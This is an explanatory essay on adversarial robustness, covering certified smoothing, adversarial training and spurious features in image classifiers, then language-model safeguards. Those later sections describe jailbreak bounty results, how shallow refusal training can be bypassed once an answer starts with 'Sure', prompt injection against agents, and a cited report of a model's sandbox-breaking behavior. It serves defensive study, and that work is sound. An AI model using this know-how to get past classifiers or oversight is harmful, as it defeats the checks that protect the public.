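The radius is useful only if f labels most noisy copies correctly, and a classifier trained on clean photographs usually doesn't. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a *certified accuracy* of only 4% at radius 0.5 when the vote is applied to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

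Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their classifier on noisy images. Their defence is therefore only partly an add-on, because removing the vote would leave the tolerance to noise in the classifier's weights.

Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, so that each vote comes from f(denoise(x + noise)). This denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added, which is a much easier and better-understood task than removing the attacker's changes, as a purifier must. They trained denoisers to restore the original image and then to preserve the label the classifier would have given it. When they couldn't access a classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers. They used this approach to protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

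Diffusion models made the custom denoiser unnecessary. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and trained neither. They chose the diffusion step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², so that its noise level matched the noise added to the image. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. They then removed all the noise in one step, because the usual many-step process gives sharper pictures but tends to add false details that can make the image look like something else.

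The table shows results on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is that of the smoothed classifier.

| What the vote uses | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12% | 4% |
| The same network with a denoiser trained without access to its weights | 56% | 31% |
| The same network with a denoiser trained with access to its weights | 60% | 33% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 49% |
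| Larger classifier with a diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The last row shows that an unmodified classifier can have a strong guarantee, but not that denoising generally beats training on noise, because Carlini and colleagues used a much larger classifier that was also trained on additional data. Without smoothing, it scores 88.6% on clean images, so smoothing lowers its accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Certified accuracy also falls quickly at larger radii, to 54.3% at radius 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0, where the best specially trained model in their comparison reaches 23.4%. They suspect that the diffusion model adds misleading content when the noise is heavy.

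The defence is "free" in that it needs no training, but it is slow to run. Denoising and classifying one noisy copy of an image took 1.5 seconds on an A100, a graphics chip built for data centres, and each certificate used 10,000 copies. At that rate, certifying one ImageNet image would take about four hours, and even classifying it by a vote among 100 copies would take two and a half minutes. That may be acceptable for checking a few medical scans, but not for a camera in a moving car.

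Work from 2025 still builds on this design. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion denoisers in a method that varies the noise level from image to image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each input and extend the proof to cover this. They report that their method can raise both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet.

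Some of the gains come from changing the classifier. Denoised images differ slightly from the photographs a classifier learned from, so Carlini and colleagues also briefly trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images, which raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the difference between the images to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and trains the classifier to withstand them. It claims the best certified accuracy to date on three datasets, including ImageNet. The denoiser and the vote can still be removed, but the training is a retrofit that makes the classifier's own weights part of the protection.

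## Training a classifier to be robust

Both defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018 relied on adversarial training. In this method, a program alters every batch of training images to try to make the network misclassify them, and the network learns from the altered images with their correct labels.

### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimised the worst-case loss instead:

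min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, S allowed the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8, as in the attacks on DiffPure. The inner problem is to find the change to an image that most harms its classification, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this harm small.

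The inner step is a short attack called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each colour value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.

The outer step is an ordinary weight update, calculated on the altered image. Danskin's theorem implies that this update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily. Each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

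Training against a weak attack gives poor results. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against an attack that makes one large move instead of several small ones. When the limit was large, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes this attack produces but had no robustness against PGD. To check whether PGD was missing more damaging changes, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, which is a reasonable inference but not a guarantee like the one randomized smoothing provides.

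The network also has to be large enough to keep its answer constant in a small region around every image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label.

Their large CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, another network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

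### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit patterns in real images that predict the label, rather than quirks of the network.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

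To show that such features exist in real data, they built a training set of images with the wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a dog to a person, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

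In one version they chose each target at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as making "cat" the target for every dog. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a simpler version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
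| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations. What it learned also worked on real cats, so the alterations must contain patterns also found in real cats. Goh later found that traces of robust features in the alterations could account for a small part of this accuracy.

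The fixed rule excludes that explanation. In that training set, a dog's shape reliably predicts the label "cat", so a network that relied on shape would call real dogs cats. The 43.7% score must therefore come from the faint patterns, which the network learned even though an obvious pattern also predicted the labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as the training image. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's representation, a classifier trained on them had almost no robustness. A classifier's robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the training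 method.

This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned the most from these images.

The paper's title overstates the case, however. In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and points out that the theory of non-robust features doesn't cover them. Non-robust features are still enough to make an ordinary classifier vulnerable. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024)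 proves this for artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. On such data, ordinary training produces an accurate network that small changes can fool, while adversarial training learns the robust features.

### One strong clue and 900 weak ones

If non-robust features predict the label, a network that ignores them loses information. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show that this can make a loss of accuracy unavoidable.

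The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. A strong feature x₁ equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. Suppose there are also 900 weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.1y and variance 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as y only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its mean of 0.1y is three standard deviations from zero, and it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

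An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can move each weak feature that far towards the wrong label. This changes the mean of the average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift can't change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% with or without the attack.

No combination of the features can score 99.9% on clean inputs and 95% under attack. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ indicates the wrong class and the weak features indicate the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The attacker can create the same conflict in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it follows the weak features just as often there and gets at most a fifth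 of those inputs right. This limits its robust accuracy to 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so one with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%.

More training data would not remove the conflict, because it is part of the problem itself. With real images, though, the amount of data can affect which training method gives higher clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on only a few images of handwritten digits raised clean accuracy, probably because the altered copies served as extra examples. Adversarial training on the full dataset lowered clean accuracy.

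The proof also assumes that no feature is both robust and almost perfectly predictive. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds that classifier, though ordinary training does not. People can recognise most photographs despite tiny changes, which suggests that real images are at least partly like this second problem. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

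### The cost on real benchmarks

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what a similar network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The last column of the table shows how far the robust models' clean accuracy falls below that of ordinary networks with the same or a related architecture.

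| Images and attacker's limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, each value by 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |

The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. It is also the least certain, because for 94 of the 184 matched models Bunzel couldn't find a published score for the same architecture and used one from a related architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the smallest of the four gaps grows to 4.0.

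These figures may understate the loss of clean accuracy. About a quarter of the robust models in the two tests with a limit of 8 trained on additional data, which tends to raise clean accuracy too. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better ones exist.

The averages also mix early models with recent ones, and the best models have improved on both measures. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model, which keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack, scores 93.6% on clean images, about 6 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network. Better methods and larger networks have therefore reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images, but the robust model still makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them as the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%.

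### Steps added after adversarial training

Bunzel describes all 186 models as adversarially trained, but some of the leading ones are hybrids. The most robust model in each of the four tests also uses MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024 to improve a network after training. MeanSparse replaces a feature's value with the feature's average when the two differ by less than a threshold. If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 3.0 stays the same. A perturbation that only pushes features slightly away from their averages therefore has no effect on later layers.

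MeanSparse is an add-on, because the network underneath still works without it and keeps the robustness it got from training. The robustness MeanSparse adds needs careful testing, because removing small deviations makes the output flat in places, as rounding does, and this can leave an attack without a useful gradient. Results from a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack are therefore weaker evidence for this added robustness than for the robustness from training.

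MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one that is more accurate on clean images. It has the smallest accuracy gap of the 98 models in its CIFAR-10 test, with a clean accuracy of 95.2%. It is hard to stop the ordinary classifier from deciding the answer on attacked images. Suppose an attacked image of a cat makes the ordinary classifier 99% confident in "dog", while the robust one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%. A plain average gives "dog" 64.5%, so the attack succeeds. MixedNUTS instead mixes the two nonlinearly, which can give the robust classifier more influence when it is confident. MixedNUTS needs no further training, but it has to run two networks, and all of its robustness still depends on the adversarially trained one.

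### More data or a bigger network

Larger networks and datasets might make classifiers more robust without any special training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. The changes could be large and obvious, and none of the attacks used the network's gradients. For each classifier, they measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

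The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. But the larger networks also tended to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset in the study to the largest without changing the network's size would lower the rate by only about 2 points.

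The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The most robust classifier in the study, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two classifiers trained on about 155 times as many images did nearly as well. The classifiers differ in many other ways, so the study can't show that selecting the images caused the difference in robustness.

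These results mostly concern ordinary training and visible changes, so they don't show how robust such networks would be to PGD. For adversarial training, Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network size and the amount of artificial training data but levels off near 90%. It levels off partly because some attacked images also fool people, so their original labels may no longer be correct.

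### Robust to one change but not another

Adversarial training protects against the changes in S, but changes outside S may still fool the classifier. For example, an attacker could move three colour values in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone. By the measure used for randomized smoothing, this is no larger than changing every value by 8, but the training never included such images. Larger changes of the same type as those in S can also succeed. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that limit.

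Zimmerli and colleagues saw a similar failure with visible changes. They retrained a ResNet-50 on a dataset in which half of the images had a faint geometric pattern over them. The network then performed well on images with patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not on images with patterns in new colours. Six people who sorted images with the hardest pattern into ten classes got more than 93% right, so the images were still recognisable.

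A network's structure can also make it robust, but the designer must again decide which changes it should ignore. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) describes a four-layer network with about 5,000 weights that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. The first layer pushes every pixel towards "on", "off" or "undecided", so small changes in brightness mostly disappear. A later layer compares the image with eight learned shapes, each in 32 slightly rotated, stretched or shifted versions, and keeps the best match for each shape. The network was trained with random noise added to the images but without adversarial training, and it scored about 92% under AutoAttack. However, the near-rounding in the first layer could hide gradients, and the design relies on facts about handwritten digits that have no obvious equivalent in photographs.

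### Retraining only the readout

Many failures happen without an attacker. In Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, snow was a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

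An ordinary classifier did badly on birds with mismatched backgrounds, but it had still learned to recognise birds. In the most extreme case, every training image had a matching background, and worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier scored 94%, nearly as high as a classifier trained only on birds against grey.

The fault was therefore mostly in the readout. Suppose the encoder gives "bird type" a value of +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and gives "background" a value of +1 for water and −1 for land. If the readout computes 1 × (bird type) + 2 × (background), a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier labels it a landbird. With weights of 2 and 0.2 and the same encoder, the score would be 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the classifier would correctly label it a waterbird.

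Kirichenko and colleagues do this by training a network in the ordinary way, then replacing its readout with a new one fitted on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. They tried the method on four tasks, including finding people with blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
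|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results are about as good as those of the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy falls for the same reason as in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem. The average weights each group by how common it is in the training data, where the background helps to predict the bird, so a classifier that stops using the background loses information.

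The results imply that ordinary training can learn the right features even when the finished classifier hardly uses them. The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, where it probably learned a good deal about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks without this pretraining. They joined two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. The digit always matched the label in training, and the network relied on it so completely that it scored 0% whenever the digit and the picture disagreed. A new readout could still recover the harder picture from the representation with high accuracy. The readout failed only when the digit always matched the label in training and the other picture was a much harder photograph of a car or a truck.

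The method also requires someone to know what the spurious feature is and collect balanced examples, although most rival methods need such data too, to choose their settings. The new readout can't use information that the encoder has discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes lose important attributes before the last layer, and that a readout with access to selected features from every layer does significantly better on several benchmarks.

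Some biases are also too deep in the network for a new readout to correct. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting only its readout on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

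A new readout would probably help less with adversarial examples, which Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test, because an adversarial perturbation can change the encoder's description of the bird. Changing the background leaves that description mostly intact, so a new readout can still rely on it.

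## Safeguards for language models, outside the model and inside it

A language model might explain how to make a weapon, or an agent built on it might obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. As with image classifiers, developers can add protection around the finished model or build it into the model through training. People keep finding ways past both kinds of protection. These are called *jailbreaks*, and a *universal jailbreak* works on most questions about a dangerous subject. The outer layers currently give stronger protection against dangerous requests, but only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls.

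### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built Anthropic's best-known outer layer from a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. It names permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. The classifiers are themselves language models, and training them takes four steps:

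1. Have a model without safety training write requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Reword and translate these examples to make them more varied.
3. Have a language model invent new jailbreaks, and add those.
4. Mix in a large pool of ordinary harmless text, and fine-tune the classifiers on the result.

One classifier examines the user's input. A second estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and trains new classifiers without changing the main model.

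Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that about 183 took an active part and together spent over 3,000 hours on it. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. None of their 113 reports contained such answers to all ten questions, though nine contained them for more than six. But this version also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product.

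An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% describe different systems, because the participants never targeted the improved version. Its rules also covered only chemical weapons. With the early version's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

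### Screening everything at little cost

An answer can look harmless until one sees the request that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which examines the answer together with the conversation. It needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

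The first way to save computation was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the cascade to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones. The second was to use a linear probe as the small classifier. The main model has already computed its activations, so applying a probe to them adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

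Such a probe is awkward to train because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning low. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 3, the last gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalised for low scores at the start of a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any false alarm.

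Suppose the second-stage classifier would use 1 unit of compute to check all traffic. In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier uses a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. For the exchanges the probe passes on, the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone.

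In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
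| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older design added roughly 24%, as the 2025 system did. That is a real achievement, but the other two improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its robustness figure comes from a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's rate, that many attempts would have produced one or two jailbreaks, so the difference could be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort.

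The probe uses the model's internals but is still an add-on. It fits only one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each release.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model with and without some of these layers. It released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company's announcement, which calls them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair confirms that they have identical weights. The same is true of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

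Fable 5.1 has the newer design, with a probe that screens all traffic for hacking and a separate classifier that helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request. With these safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic publishes no such scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired throughout the tests and it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Fable's weights still contain the ability to write exploits, and only the outer layers keep the public from using it.

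Layers that block a broader subject interrupt more harmless work. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it said the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts single requests, but scope matters too, because Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry, while the earlier ones covered only weapons. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

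Outside testers have found the layers hard to get past. A bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and did not get a working exploit from that model alone.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely. Delay is useful to a company that hosts its model, because the company can watch the attempts and respond. Athalye and colleagues argued that slowing an attacker down doesn't make an image classifier more robust, which is right when the attacker can work in private.

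### Restricting what an agent can do

Even when the user is honest, an agent may read an email or web page containing instructions meant to redirect it. This is called a *prompt injection*. Fine-tuning a model to ignore such instructions does not guarantee protection, because the model may still fail to recognise some of them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to keep the agent safe even when the model is fooled. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work:

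1. A privileged language model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program, without seeing any untrusted text.
2. A quarantined language model processes the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the colleague named in some meeting notes. The program opens the notes, gets the address from the quarantined model, and sends the email. If a stranger has changed the address in the notes, the quarantined model will return the wrong one. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, not from the user. If the policy forbids sending confidential files to an outside address taken from such a source, the email isn't sent.

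CaMeL's guarantee covers actions. Untrusted text can't make the system send data anywhere the policy forbids, and it can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives that text. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's output is true, so a planted sentence could still distort a summary, and the user might act on it. The protection also depends on someone writing a good policy.

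On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest utility cost" and expects this to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But some loss is built into the design, because a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" is hard to plan without reading the email, and CaMeL prevents the email from determining the plan.

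### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The standard safeguard inside the model is *refusal training*, which fine-tunes a model on examples of harmful requests so that it declines them. Sharma and colleagues compared it with their classifiers on a sample of prompts people had written to attack the early system. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage because people wrote the prompts to get past safeguards.

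Refusal training does far better on plain harmful requests. Without any outer layer, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic puts a page of instructions before each conversation, the rate rose to 99.5%. These instructions are also an outer layer, and a very easy one to add, yet they removed about nine-tenths of the failures. They also made the model slightly too cautious, raising refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged the harmful activity but gave too much practical detail.

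In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied open models from Google and Meta to explain why refusal training fails under pressure. They found that the training's effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer.

For example, suppose a model begins its answer to a certain harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and then gives the harmful details. Training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% but leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The harmful answer is now 900 times less likely, so by the usual measure the training has worked very well. But if an answer does begin with "Sure", it continues just as it would have before training.

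Qi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with a loss that protects the probabilities of the early tokens. This helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and controls the loss, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from using a different loss.

Other researchers have tried to extend the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages and measures how strongly the training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times that of standard training on the same kind of examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard training, so even ordinary refusal training has some effect beyond the opening.

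The model may also recognise harmful content far beyond the point in an answer where refusal training stops having much effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless answers deep into the text, and more easily as the answer got longer. The signal was clear only at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the words of the answer itself. Cunningham and colleagues' probe does well on those words, perhaps because it combines every layer and averages over many tokens. The information is already in the model, but using it takes an added component or more training.

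### Changing the representation of harmful content

*Short-circuiting* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) and *latent adversarial training* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) target the model's activations instead of its first words. Cunningham and colleagues mention both as ways to fine-tune a model with a loss computed on its internals.

Short-circuiting trains the model against a frozen copy of itself. The loss penalises similarity between the directions of the two models' activations on harmful text, and any difference between their activations on ordinary text. If the frozen copy represents a passage about making a weapon as (1, 0), training might move the model's own activation to (0, 1). Later layers learned to continue from (1, 0), so they no longer produce a coherent answer. The method acts wherever the harmful content appears, so it doesn't depend on how the answer begins.

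Latent adversarial training works like Mądry and colleagues' method for images, except that the attack makes small changes to a hidden layer, chosen to increase harmful behaviour. Activations can change by any amount, so they are easier to search in small steps than text, which comes in whole words. The designer also doesn't need to guess which wording would cause the harmful state. But real text may not be able to produce the same changes in the activations, so robustness to these changes doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks made through text.

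Both methods are retrofitted to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. They change how the model represents that material, which is not the same as removing it, and further training may be able to restore the old behaviour.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all by filtering it out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a language model first learns. The models resisted later fine-tuning meant to give them the missing knowledge. This makes sense, because that fine-tuning has to teach a subject from the beginning, whereas undoing refusal training only has to bring back something the model can already do.

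The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, because filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to read and reason. A model that can search the web could find the missing text itself. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the information and can't easily get it.

It also forces the developer to decide what is dangerous before training begins. If the filter removes useful biology or misses a dangerous document, the developer can't fix the mistake by changing a threshold. Restoring the biology takes more training, and reliably removing what the model learned from the document may require pretraining again.

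### Who holds the weights

These measures differ most when a developer publishes its model's weights.

| Measure | After the weights are public | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Anyone can run the model without them | A new classifier or threshold |
| CaMeL | Users can keep it, and have good reason to | New policies or code |
| Refusal training, altered representations | They remain until somebody trains them away | Retraining and retesting the model |
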